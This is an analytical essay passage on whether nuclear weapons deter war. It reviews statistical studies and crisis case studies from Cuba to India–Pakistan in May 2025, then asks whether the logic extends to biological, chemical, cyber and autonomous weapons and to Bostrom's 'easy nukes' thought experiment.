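In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (2009), Michael Horowitz studied whether the length of time a state has had nuclear weapons affects reciprocation, which means answering a military challenge with a threat or force instead of letting it pass. New possessors were significantly more likely to reciprocate challenges, and their opponents were more likely to reciprocate challenges from them. Both effects reversed with time.

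This makes the speed of spread important. In 2026 every possessor except North Korea has had the bomb for at least 28 years. If 21 more states acquired it within a decade, 70 per cent of possessors would have had it for ten years or less. If Horowitz is right, Waltz seems wise to prefer gradual spread but wrong to be confident that new possessors become cautious at once.

However, the effect of experience is hard to separate from other things that changed over the same years. The first states to acquire these weapons did so at the height of the Cold War and gained experience with them as times grew calmer. They also built forces that could survive an attack, which might have made them calmer even if they had learned nothing. If so, a new possessor that quickly bought missile submarines might skip some of the dangerous period, while one that never managed to protect its weapons might stay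 in it.

Other studies examine crises rather than pairs of states. *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (Asal and Beardsley, 2007) found that a crisis was less likely to end in war when more of the states in it had nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) used data on all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and corrected for two possible selection effects. It found that opponents of nuclear-armed states held back from violent aggression, but that the weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. It also found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises.

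Sobek, Foster and Robison found that the risk of conflict grew as a state got closer to the bomb, which they explain by the commitment problem that can tempt a rival to attack early. Sanaei (2021), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, cites the same research as showing that a state's chance of being attacked drops considerably once it has the bomb. This supports Waltz's belief that the bomb protects its owner.

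Ali Sanaei's study concerns how tightly states control their nuclear weapons. In his model, a state without nuclear weapons challenges a possessor over something minor. If they fight, the war may turn nuclear without authorisation from the possessor's leaders, with probability ρ. The challenger's expected gain from fighting is (1 − ρ)w − ρC, where w is the value to it of a conventional war and C is its loss in a nuclear one. If w is 5 and C is 1,000, the expected gain is about 4 when ρ is 0.1 per cent, but about minus 5 when ρ is 1 per cent. Poor control therefore discourages challengers. It also frightens the possessor's leaders, who become less willing to answer a challenge.

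Sanaei found both patterns in the data. Because ρ can't be observed, he had to estimate it indirectly, which makes the test weaker than the model. His result is also hard to square with Horowitz's. Sagan expects new possessors to have looser control of their weapons than old ones. On Sanaei's account, that should make them less likely to reciprocate challenges, but Horowitz found them more likely to. Perhaps new possessors control their weapons better than Sagan expects, or their confidence in a new bomb outweighs their worry about it.

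### Is the long peace unusual?

Some researchers ask whether the peace between great powers since 1945 has lasted longer than chance would explain, rather than comparing pairs of states. If wars start at random, with an average of m years between them, the chance of a gap of at least T years is e^(−T/m). The result depends on which wars the researchers use to calculate m.

Between 1816 and 1945 great powers fought one another in the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870, the Russo-Japanese War, the Soviet-Japanese border fighting of 1939 and the two world wars. These eight wars in 130 years average one every 16 years, and at that rate a gap as long as the 81 years since 1945 has a probability of about 0.7 per cent. If we count only general wars, which drew in most of the great powers, and start in 1701, there were six by 1945. At that rate of one every 41 years, the same gap has a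 probability of about 14 per cent. The long peace therefore looks remarkable only in the first calculation. Both calculations slightly overstate how unusual it is, because people began asking the question only after the gap had grown long.

*Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, a 2018 paper by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, analyses the sizes and timing of 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. War deaths have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous wars kill far more people than all the others together. Long quiet stretches between enormous wars are normal in such data. Clauset found that the period since 1945 was consistent with no change in the underlying process, and that the current quiet stretch would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a lasting change.

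The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was similarly sceptical in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force relative to their opportunities to do so, and found that this rate did not decline during the Cold War but fell after it ended. He also found no downward trend in how deadly wars become once they start. The timing is hard to reconcile with the view that the bomb caused a general decline in conflict, since arsenals were largest during the Cold War. But Waltz's claim is narrower, covering only states that have the bomb or face it.

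Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård replied in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (2020). They modelled wars of all sizes, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest, and looked for the year when the pattern had most likely changed. They found evidence of a shift to less deadly wars, most probably in 1950.

This disagreement is partly about statistical power. Clauset's test could easily miss a real change, because his data include only 58 years after 1945, a short period for judging events that might happen once or twice a century. Although the test didn't show that the world has become safer, it doesn't rule that out.

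Even if there was a definite change around 1950, its cause would be unclear. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, but the American alliances, the United Nations and the memory of the Second World War were also new. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) counts the nuclear era as one of two facts in favour of the theory that wars are more common when attacking is easier than defending. Overall, it finds the evidence from Europe's wars "decidedly mixed".

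### The states that get the bomb

Steward calculates that since 1946 nuclear-armed states have made up 3.75 per cent of the world's states on average but have taken part in 19.8 per cent of its wars. Nuclear weapons can't be the whole reason, because Britain, France, Russia and the United States fought wars long before they had them. States also don't acquire nuclear weapons at random. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites research linking demand for the weapons to long rivalries and military disputes.

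Comparing pairs of states in which both have nuclear weapons with all other pairs can hide a real benefit if the weapons are concentrated among bitter rivals. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs, ten are bitter rivals with a 5 per cent yearly chance of war, and the rest have a 0.1 per cent chance. In six of the rivalries both sides acquire nuclear weapons, which halves their risk to 2.5 per cent. The other 94 pairs have an average risk of 0.3 per cent, so a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that nuclear weapons had made war about eight times as likely.

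Controls for past conflict help, but they don't capture everything that makes a government want a bomb. Gartzke and Jo (2009), in *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, tried to address this by replacing actual possession of nuclear weapons with each state's likelihood of having them, predicted from its other characteristics. They found that the weapons raised a state's diplomatic standing without much affecting whether it fought. The coefficient for diplomatic recognition was 0.168 (standard error 0.033), which later researchers reproduced exactly from the original data. The method works only if the characteristics used for the prediction have no separate effect on disputes. This is a demanding assumption, because wealth, power and rivalry plausibly affect both whether a state has nuclear weapons and whether it gets into disputes.

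Steward compares states with their own pasts and reports that, during the Cold War, their disputes escalated to war only a third as often after they got nuclear weapons as before. But governments tend to seek nuclear weapons after periods of conflict. India tested a device after wars in 1962, 1965 and 1971, and Pakistan began its programme after losing the last of these. If the worst years come just before a state acquires the weapons, some improvement is likely afterwards even if the weapons have no effect.

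Studies of nuclear threats may have a related problem. Bell and Miller cite work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann which found that nuclear weapons do little to help states force concessions from others. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser 2026) argues that the debate neglects strategic selection. A government that fears a nuclear-armed state may give way before it is threatened, and so never appear in a list of threats. The governments on the list would then be unusually stubborn, and nuclear weapons would look less useful than they are.

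Selection can also make the bomb look safer than it is. Suppose half the states seeking it have aggressive rivals and an 8 per cent yearly chance of war, while the other half have cautious rivals and a 2 per cent chance. If the aggressive rivals destroy the programmes they fear, only states with cautious rivals acquire the bomb. Their risk of war would be a quarter of the others' even if the bomb had no effect. Israeli air raids destroyed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and neither country acquired the bomb, so there are no data on how they and their enemies would have behaved if they had.

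## What crises between nuclear-armed states show

Records of particular crises can sometimes show why a leader decided to stop, which regressions can't. Nuclear-armed states have had few enough serious confrontations that we can go through the main ones.

Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, set out the stability-instability paradox in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. If both sides can retaliate after any first strike, neither will start an all-out nuclear war. Each can then attack the other in small ways, because a nuclear reply would be suicidal. Snyder also considered the opposite argument, that leaders would avoid small fights too, for fear that one might grow out of control. In a passage quoted in The National Interest, Waltz takes this second view to an extreme, claiming that small conventional forces are as good as large ones because nobody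 can use large forces against a nuclear power.

The two predictions differ over how fast the risk of nuclear war rises with the size of an attack. Robert Powell builds this trade-off between force and risk into a model of brinkmanship, in which a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more determined side. Suppose a leader would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. A full offensive is worth 10 to him but carries a 2 per cent risk of such a war, so he expects to lose 10 overall. A raid is worth only 2, but if its risk is 0.05 per cent, he expects to gain 1.5. He launches the raid instead, as the paradox predicts. If the raid's risk is 0.3 per cent, he expects to lose 1 and does nothing.

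Small attacks that became bolder once both sides had secure nuclear forces would support the paradox, as would attackers' private statements that the bomb made them feel safe. It would count against the paradox if a government wanted to make a small attack and could have done so, but gave it up for fear of nuclear war. Private records are better evidence than speeches, because leaders in a crisis have reasons to sound fearless or frightened whatever they feel.

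### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States had roughly eight times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. When Kennedy learned that Khrushchev was installing missiles in Cuba, his military chiefs wanted to bomb them. He chose a naval blockade instead, and Khrushchev turned back the ships carrying more missiles. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed beforehand to bomb the launch site if this happened, but he held off. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove its missiles from Turkey. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba.

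Khrushchev's letters show that he feared nuclear war. He warned Kennedy on 26 October that if the two of them clashed, "reciprocal extermination will begin". When Fidel Castro urged him to strike first if the Americans invaded, he replied that this would have started a thermonuclear world war. Both passages are about nuclear war, although Mueller is right that Khrushchev also wrote about the two world wars he had lived through. Kennedy feared that an attack on Cuba would lead to a Soviet move against West Berlin, which the Americans could hardly have defended without nuclear weapons.

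Kennedy gave up limited strikes that his generals wanted during the Cuban missile crisis, which is good evidence that fear of escalation can prevent small attacks. The crisis is poor evidence for the stability-instability paradox, the idea that smaller conflicts become more likely when both sides feel secure, since Khrushchev seems to have sent the missiles partly out of insecurity. Direct confrontations between the superpowers became rarer after the crisis, as both sides' nuclear forces became safer from attack, though they kept backing opposite sides in other countries' wars.

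### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

By 1969 China had possessed nuclear weapons for five years, but it had few of them and little means of hitting Moscow, while the Soviet Union had thousands. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about thirty. Soviet forces retaliated on 15 March with tanks and artillery. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites.

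Neither side sent an army deep into the other's territory, and the Soviet Union did not attack China's nuclear sites. Chinese leaders were frightened enough to agree to border talks and, in October, to leave Beijing in case of a surprise attack. There is less evidence that China's bomb frightened Moscow. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, recalled that a senior general, Nikolai Ogarkov, had opposed a strike because China's huge population would fight an endless guerrilla war. That reason fits Mueller's argument that the prospect of a long conventional war can deter states without nuclear weapons.

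The ambush itself fits neither prediction well. China had no secure second strike, so by Snyder's reasoning it shouldn't have felt safe enough to attack. If fear of escalation prevents small fights, it should have prevented this one. Mao seems not to have expected such a strong reaction, and fear of escalation came afterwards.

### Kargil and the 2001–02 stand-off

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Their prime ministers met at Lahore the following February, and peace looked possible, but the Pakistani army was already preparing to cross the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. That spring its soldiers occupied heights of 14,000 to 16,000 feet near Kargil, overlooking the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh, as Sood (2026), a former Indian diplomat, describes in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*.

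During the 1999 Kargil war, India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control. By 28 May it had lost two aircraft and a helicopter. Two days later Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", though a spokesman soon denied that this meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, a White House official at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had detected Pakistani nuclear preparations. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, denied moving any nuclear weapons. In July President Clinton refused to help Pakistan, and by the end of the month its troops had withdrawn.

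Kargil is the best case for the paradox. Pakistan seized land from a much larger neighbour within about a year of testing the bomb, and Sood believes its army was counting on the bomb for immunity. The telephone calls that Indian intelligence intercepted prove that the army planned the operation, but they don't show why it expected to get away with it. Pakistan had also sent infiltrators into Indian Kashmir in 1965, when neither country had the bomb.

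India responded to Pakistani incursions into Kashmir in 1965 by invading Pakistani Punjab, but in 1999 it stayed on its own side of the Line of Control. Fear of nuclear war would explain the change, but India also won a good deal of foreign support by looking restrained.

The next crisis began on 13 December 2001, when gunmen attacked India's parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. Yusuf and Zeb (2026) write in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* that India planned a large commando raid across the Line of Control for January and then called it off. In May 2002 gunmen attacked an army camp and killed more than thirty people, including soldiers' families, and war again looked close. Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. India never crossed the Line of Control, and it began moving its troops back in October.

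General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, had told two visiting Italian physicists in January that Pakistan would use them only if India took a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy or destabilised it politically. A small Indian attack would have done none of these things, but India didn't launch one.

Brajesh Mishra, India's national security adviser, later said the government was "fairly certain" Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if Indian troops crossed the border. He doubted it would use them but expected all-out war. This is the clearest testimony from South Asia that fear of escalation stopped a limited attack. But Mishra was speaking from memory, and India had other reasons to wait. Its reserves took more than a month to reach the border, and by then Pakistan was ready. The American government,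 which needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, was also pressing India to hold back.

Both predictions could be right about this rivalry. Pakistan wanted to change the line in Kashmir and India was content to keep it, so the bomb may have made Pakistan bolder and India more careful. This differs somewhat from Snyder's paradox, in which the attacker feels safe because escalation is unlikely. Pakistan has the weaker army, so it is safe only if India thinks escalation is fairly likely. Otherwise India could use its larger forces.

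India held back again in November 2008, after ten gunmen from a Pakistani group killed 174 people in Mumbai. Sood found that officials in Delhi disagreed about why. Some attributed the restraint to Pakistan's willingness to use nuclear weapons first. Others thought India had no way to hit the group's leaders without killing bystanders. India's actions after it acquired better weapons suggest that the second explanation was at least partly right.

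### Balakot, 2019

India's policy changed in September 2016, after militants killed nineteen soldiers at Uri. Special forces crossed the Line of Control for a few hours, and this time the government announced it. Pakistan denied the raid had taken place, so it did not have to respond.

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed at least forty Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama. India sent twelve aircraft to bomb what it called a militant training camp at Balakot, outside Kashmir. The next day Pakistani aircraft attacked in Indian-held Kashmir. According to Yusuf and Zeb, the pilots had orders to miss their military targets by 500 yards, to show that they could have hit them. Yusuf became Pakistan's national security adviser later that year, so he isn't a neutral witness. In the air battle that followed, Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot.

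Both governments then raised the nuclear danger with the Americans. Pakistan called a meeting of its National Command Authority, which decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, recalled that Indian officials told him Pakistan was preparing a nuclear attack. Pakistan's army chief told John Bolton, the American national security adviser, that India had moved first to deploy its nuclear weapons. Pompeo wrote that it took a few hours to convince each side that the other wasn't preparing for nuclear war.

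Sood suspects some exaggeration, and Yusuf and Zeb report that Pakistani leaders never really thought India would fit nuclear warheads to its missiles. These warnings are weak evidence of fear because they were also a reliable way to get Washington's attention. India did threaten missile strikes, but Pakistani leaders expected them to be conventional. Pakistan released the pilot, and India didn't fire the missiles.

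### May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. India attacked nine sites on 7 May, including two in the heart of Pakistani Punjab. According to Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), India avoided military targets, including Pakistan's air defences, on the first night and may have lost aircraft as a result. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six, and Clary finds evidence for up to four.

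Drone attacks followed for two nights. Pakistan denied launching any, so strikes that India described as retaliation looked to Pakistanis like fresh aggression. On the night of 9 May both sides escalated. Pakistan fired conventional ballistic missiles, and India attacked at least eleven military sites, including Nur Khan air base, which is within a few kilometres of the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. The ceasefire came the following afternoon. Fewer than 200 people had died, many of them in shelling along the Line of Control.

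Neither side tried to seize territory, their ground forces didn't exchange fire south of Kashmir, and their navies stayed out of the fighting. Neither seems to have sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace, but Clary attributes that to respect for air defences, so nuclear weapons don't explain all of the restraint.

There were few open nuclear signals. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority early on 10 May, but about three hours later the defence minister said that nobody had scheduled one. India's army chief has since said that nuclear weapons never came up in the hotline talks between the two armies, according to Indian Defense News' *SIPRI Alerts* (2026). The American government was more worried. On 8 May Vice-President Vance had called the conflict "none of our business", but the next day he phoned India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, after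 receiving intelligence that officials described as alarming. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) cites a later Wall Street Journal report that American intelligence on 9 May suggested India had fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, which made officials in Washington fear nuclear escalation.

McClafferty draws on interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts, former diplomats and former officers. She uses a scheme by political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, who sort nuclear crises by how strongly each side is tempted to use nuclear weapons first and how well leaders can control escalation. The most dangerous kind combines strong temptation with poor control. McClafferty puts the May 2025 crisis at the other extreme, which Bell and Macdonald call the stability-instability model. Both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and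 believed they could control the fighting, so they took greater conventional risks.

This is the best evidence that leaders reason as the paradox predicts, though people who have just come through a crisis tend to think they were in control of it. Many Pakistani experts also reject the model. Their country's doctrine is meant to prevent limited wars by convincing India that any sizeable attack could turn nuclear. After the ceasefire, Modi declared that India would no longer tolerate "nuclear blackmail" and would strike again after any terrorist attack. Pakistan's government insisted that its counter-attack had denied India the freedom to do so. If each government believes its own claim, both have a reason to go further next time.

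### Is restraint weakening?

The table covers the six crises between India and Pakistan since their nuclear tests.

| Crisis | Furthest attack by either state's forces | Main weapons used in cross-border attacks | Nuclear signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Heights just inside Indian-held Kashmir | Infantry, artillery | One vague threat, soon withdrawn |
| 2001–02 | Shelling across the Line of Control | Artillery | Missile tests, stated conditions for nuclear use |
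| Mumbai, 2008 | None | None | None |
| Uri, 2016 | A short way into Pakistani-held Kashmir | Special forces | None |
| Balakot, 2019 | Beyond Kashmir, in north-western Pakistan | Bombs and missiles from crewed aircraft | Command Authority meeting, warnings to Washington |
| May 2025 | Air bases across Pakistan; a missile intercepted about 130 km inside India | Cruise and ballistic missiles, drones, artillery | Command Authority meeting announced, then denied |

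Attacks have reached further in every crisis since 2008. Deaths haven't followed the same trend, since Kargil killed several times as many people as the fighting in 2025. McClafferty calls May 2025 the most severe confrontation since the 1971 war, whereas Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, call it the worst since Kargil. Kimball and Liang are right if severity is measured by deaths.

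Better weapons explain part of the change. In 2002 India would have needed an invasion to do much damage in Pakistani Punjab, but by 2025 it could hit a single building there from its own airspace. A government that is as cautious as before may still attack more often if its smallest useful attack has become less risky. But better weapons don't explain the choice of targets. In 2019 India boasted that it had picked a "non-military" target, and on the fourth day of fighting in 2025 it was bombing air bases. So I think restraint over conventional attacks has weakened, while neither country has come visibly closer to using a nuclear weapon.

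### Russian threats over Ukraine

Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the nuclear confrontation in the war there is between Russia and the NATO countries that support Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, President Putin warned outsiders that interference would bring consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he ordered his nuclear forces onto special alert.

NATO has not entered the war in Ukraine. It refused Ukraine's request for a no-fly zone, and in March 2022 President Biden said that direct fighting between NATO and Russia would be World War III. His statement is unusually plain evidence of fear, even though it was made in public. Sood notes that the United States had several reasons to stay out, and Ukraine wasn't an ally. But in 1991 the United States went to war against Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, over Kuwait, which wasn't an ally either.

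The threats did much less to stop the flow of weapons to Ukraine. In May 2022 Biden wrote that his government was not enabling Ukraine to strike beyond its borders. Western tanks arrived in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024, and in November 2024 he let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia. That month Russia loosened its stated conditions for nuclear use and fired a new type of missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro, but the arms deliveries continued.

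Ukraine was even less deterred. In August 2024 its troops invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months. Waltz thought a nuclear state's undisputed territory was exactly what its weapons protected, so the invasion is a serious problem for his argument.

Russia's threats seem to have worked best against a single large step, sending NATO troops into combat. They were less effective against arms deliveries to Ukraine, which Western governments could expand in small steps while watching how Russia reacted. Even so, the threats probably gained Russia time, since Ukraine waited many months for some of the weapons. Russia has been careful too, and did not bomb the Polish hubs through which the weapons passed. India has also moved in small steps, taking its attacks on Pakistan a little further in each crisis than in the last.

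### Two readings of the same record

An optimist can point out that India and Pakistan fought three wars before they tested nuclear weapons and have fought none on that scale since. Yusuf and Zeb add that both countries would have needed to take several visible steps to ready their weapons, and that there is no public evidence that Pakistan started on them in any of the five crises they studied. They regard most of the missile tests and threats as noise, intended largely for Washington. They also claim that provocative nuclear talk has decreased with each crisis. It has declined overall, but there was more of it in 2019 than in 2008 or 2016.

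Clary, whose history of the 2025 fighting supports much of this, is more pessimistic. In a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld, he compares the conflict to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to pull it again. Pakistan may have seen the strike on Nur Khan as more dangerous than India intended. India and Pakistan have also relied on American mediators, who were slow to step in this time.

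Confusion is another danger. During the Mumbai attacks in 2008, a prisoner posing as India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president and threatened war. Pakistan's military took extra precautions against an attack, and the American secretary of state did not establish that the call was a hoax until hours later.

As with the false alarms, a run of safe endings is only weak evidence that the risk is low, and the risk could have been growing quickly. Suppose the chance of nuclear use was 0.5 per cent at Kargil and doubled with each crisis, reaching 16 per cent in 2025. The chance of getting through all six crises without nuclear use would still have been 72 per cent, and the next one would carry a 32 per cent risk. If the risk had stayed at 0.5 per cent per crisis, the chance of getting through all six would have been 97 per cent. Sixteen per cent seems much too high for May 2025, when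 neither side is known to have prepared a nuclear weapon for use, but the record is still consistent with a rising risk.

The optimists' best evidence is the number of steps between a crisis and a usable weapon, and that number is falling. India has taken a dozen warheads out of storage and put them on a submarine that goes on patrol. Dawn's *Strategic sanity* warns that a submarine commander with authority to fire could do so by mistake or without orders. Kidwai, now an adviser to Pakistan's National Command Authority, has said that Pakistan may review how it deploys its own weapons in response to the submarine, according to Indian Defense News' *Pakistan Signals Nuclear Review As India's Missile And Submarine Capabilities Expand* (2026), even though many analysts regard it as an ordinary second-strike force, which ought to make a surprise attack on India pointless.

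## Whether the logic extends to other weapons and to non-state groups

India wants Pakistan to know that it has submarines carrying nuclear missiles, but not where they are. A weapon that an enemy believes exists but cannot find is close to an ideal deterrent. Few other weapons fit that description as well, and some of the groups that might acquire them have nothing that anyone could threaten.

Nuclear weapons owned by states usually deter because of four properties:

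1. Possession is visible. After a test, rivals know that the state has the bomb.
2. The effect is certain. Nobody doubts what a warhead would do to a city.
3. The sender is traceable, at least if it fires a missile from land.
4. The owner has something to lose. A government has cities, a population and its own power to protect.

Other weapons do worse on most of these.

| Weapon | Do rivals know a state has it? | Is the harm predictable? | Can a victim trace an attack? | Who might own it? |
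|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Usually | Yes | Usually, though a smuggled bomb is harder | Only states so far |
| Biological | Rarely | No | Often not | States, perhaps small groups |
| Chemical | Sometimes | Partly, since masks and suits help | Usually in battle, less often after a poisoning | States and a few groups |
| Cyber | Rarely, since revealing a method helps the target block it | No | Slowly and with doubt | States, gangs, individuals |
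| Autonomous | They can count the machines but not judge the software | Partly | Depends on where the attack starts | States and some groups |

Biological weapons are especially hard to detect, so a state that has them can look much like one that doesn't. The essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2024) cites a count of 44 countries that have been suspected of pursuing them since 1915, 18 of which probably never had a programme.

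Biological weapons also have unpredictable effects, which was one reason President Nixon renounced them in 1969. The political scientist Yelena Biberman, in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, argues that genetically engineered weapons would be nearly impossible to deter because they could take countless forms, a victim might not notice an attack at first, and investigators might never prove who was responsible.

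That seems too strong where the attacker is a state. Poor tracing matters most when the likely punishment is mild. Take the leader who stood to gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation. If the victim has only a 5 per cent chance of tracing the attack, and a 50 per cent chance of retaliating if it does, the expected loss is still 25, more than the gain. But if the victim would respond only with sanctions that cost the attacker 50, the expected loss is at most 2.5 and the attack looks worthwhile.

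Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, estimates in NTI's collection that good tracing of attacks would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10 to 25 per cent. He guesses that about half the appeal of these weapons to states is the chance to attack secretly, and that tracing could remove at most half of that. Tracing would not deter terrorists who want credit for their attacks.

Cyber attacks raise the same difficulty. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker may be able to keep a cyber attack or an act of sabotage secret, which weakens any threat of punishment. One contributor, the political scientist James Fearon, sees a small benefit in cyber weapons, because if neither side knows whether the other has got into its computers, neither can be confident that a complicated attack will work.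 But Waltz thought uncertainty about the result was what let leaders gamble on conventional war, so this caution may be fragile.

Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack, mostly do the work of existing armies and air forces. They deter by denial, so their deterrent effect depends on how well they fight. They also remove people who might refuse an order, and Waltz's argument that nobody would have obeyed Hitler in 1945 relied on such people.

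### Gas in the Second World War

Armies used gas on a large scale in the First World War. The main powers also had gas in the Second, but did not use it against one another on Europe's battlefields. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, considers fear of retaliation in kind an important reason.

The cases in which states did use gas support this. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it in China, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The victims had little or no ability to retaliate with gas when the attacks began, but they also tended to have few masks and protective suits. Gas can kill fewer people than ordinary explosives when troops are well protected, so European generals may have avoided it partly because it wouldn't have helped them much.

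Even if fear of retaliation was the main reason for restraint, chemical weapons deterred only chemical attacks. Germany invaded France and the Soviet Union even though they had chemical weapons, and both sides bombed cities with conventional explosives. Waltz expects nuclear weapons to protect their owners from conquest, which chemical weapons did not do.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq also suggests that chemical and biological weapons may not deter an attack. The United States said Iraq had these weapons and invaded anyway. The claim was false, but an attacker's decision depends on what it believes. By contrast, Fearon argues that North Korea's nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, although its population is only 7 per cent of America's. But North Korea could also do terrible damage to Seoul with conventional missiles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear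 weapons.

### A weapon nobody knew about

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then broke it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* describes a secret programme that lasted nearly two decades, with five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and factories under civilian cover. The West learned its full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

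The Soviet biological weapons programme can hardly have made Western governments more cautious, since they did not know the extent of the threat. Moscow couldn't have revealed it without admitting that it was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Koblentz (2003), in *Pathogens as Weapons*, argues that secrecy weakens deterrence and civilian control, and makes treaties harder to verify and threats harder to assess. Perhaps Soviet leaders wanted the weapons for use in a war and never meant them to deter. In that case secrecy made sense, but the weapons increased the danger without encouraging restraint.

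Rumours of a hidden weapons programme may encourage a rival to build its own weapons instead of deterring it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points out that Moscow set up its large programme at about the time Nixon ended the American one. In the late 1960s the American government had spread false hints that it had a secret biological programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, these hints may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, and so encouraged the Soviet effort.

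### A poor man's atomic bomb?

People often call chemical and biological weapons "the poor man's atomic bomb". If states see them as a substitute for nuclear weapons, those that already have nuclear weapons should have little interest in acquiring them. Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang tested this in 2014, using data on countries from 1945 to 2000.

Horowitz and Narang found that a state pursuing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons was more likely to pursue another of the three types, so at that stage they looked like complements. But once a state had nuclear weapons, its estimated risk of starting a chemical or biological programme fell to less than a millionth of what it would otherwise have been. Horowitz and Narang took this as support for the popular description of chemical and biological weapons as the "poor man's atomic bomb".

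Poor Toulabi found a simpler explanation. In their data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb, and most had biological weapons too. A state can't start a programme it already has, which is why the estimate is so small. Rauchhaus's enormous estimate for nuclear peace has much the same cause.

Poor Toulabi then repeated the tests with new data, which left out many programmes that earlier lists had included on weak evidence. Once the tests allowed for wealth, alliances and other influences, neither having nuclear weapons nor seeking them had a statistically significant effect on whether a state pursued chemical or biological ones. Wealth made no real difference either, which does not fit well with a theory about poor states.

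The new result removes the best statistical support for the idea that states see these weapons as a substitute. It also fits the history, in which most chemical and biological programmes were small and had limited aims. But it doesn't prove that no state has ever seen these weapons that way. In Horowitz and Narang's data, only five countries pursued nuclear and biological weapons at the same time, for 60 country-years out of more than 7,000, so a real effect would be easy to miss.

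### Easy nukes

So far, only governments have had nuclear weapons. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if almost anyone could have made a nuclear bomb. He imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce.

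In Bostrom's thought experiment, people can build nuclear bombs using materials such as glass and batteries. Szilard would have tried to keep this discovery secret, but other physicists would have made it too. A government might have banned nuclear physics, but the ban would have made people wonder why. Once the secret was out, some people would have destroyed cities out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. In the optimistic version, governments confiscate glass and batteries, watch everybody closely and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic version, society breaks down until nobody can build a bomb any longer.

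Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". They may be a tiny fraction of humanity, but when a weapon is easy enough to make, some of them will have it. The danger depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how much harm one attack does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, a single success would devastate civilisation.

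He contrasts this with a world in which only powerful states have the weapons, but striking first is safe. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect, whoever attacked first could escape almost unharmed. Leaders with normal motives would then have a reason to attack.

A secure second-strike capability can restrain ordinary leaders, but it cannot deter a person who doesn't mind dying and has no country to lose. Bostrom's remedy for such people is preventive policing, with surveillance good enough to stop almost anyone from carrying out an attack. He admits that this would be drastic, and he leaves open whether a technology that would require it exists.

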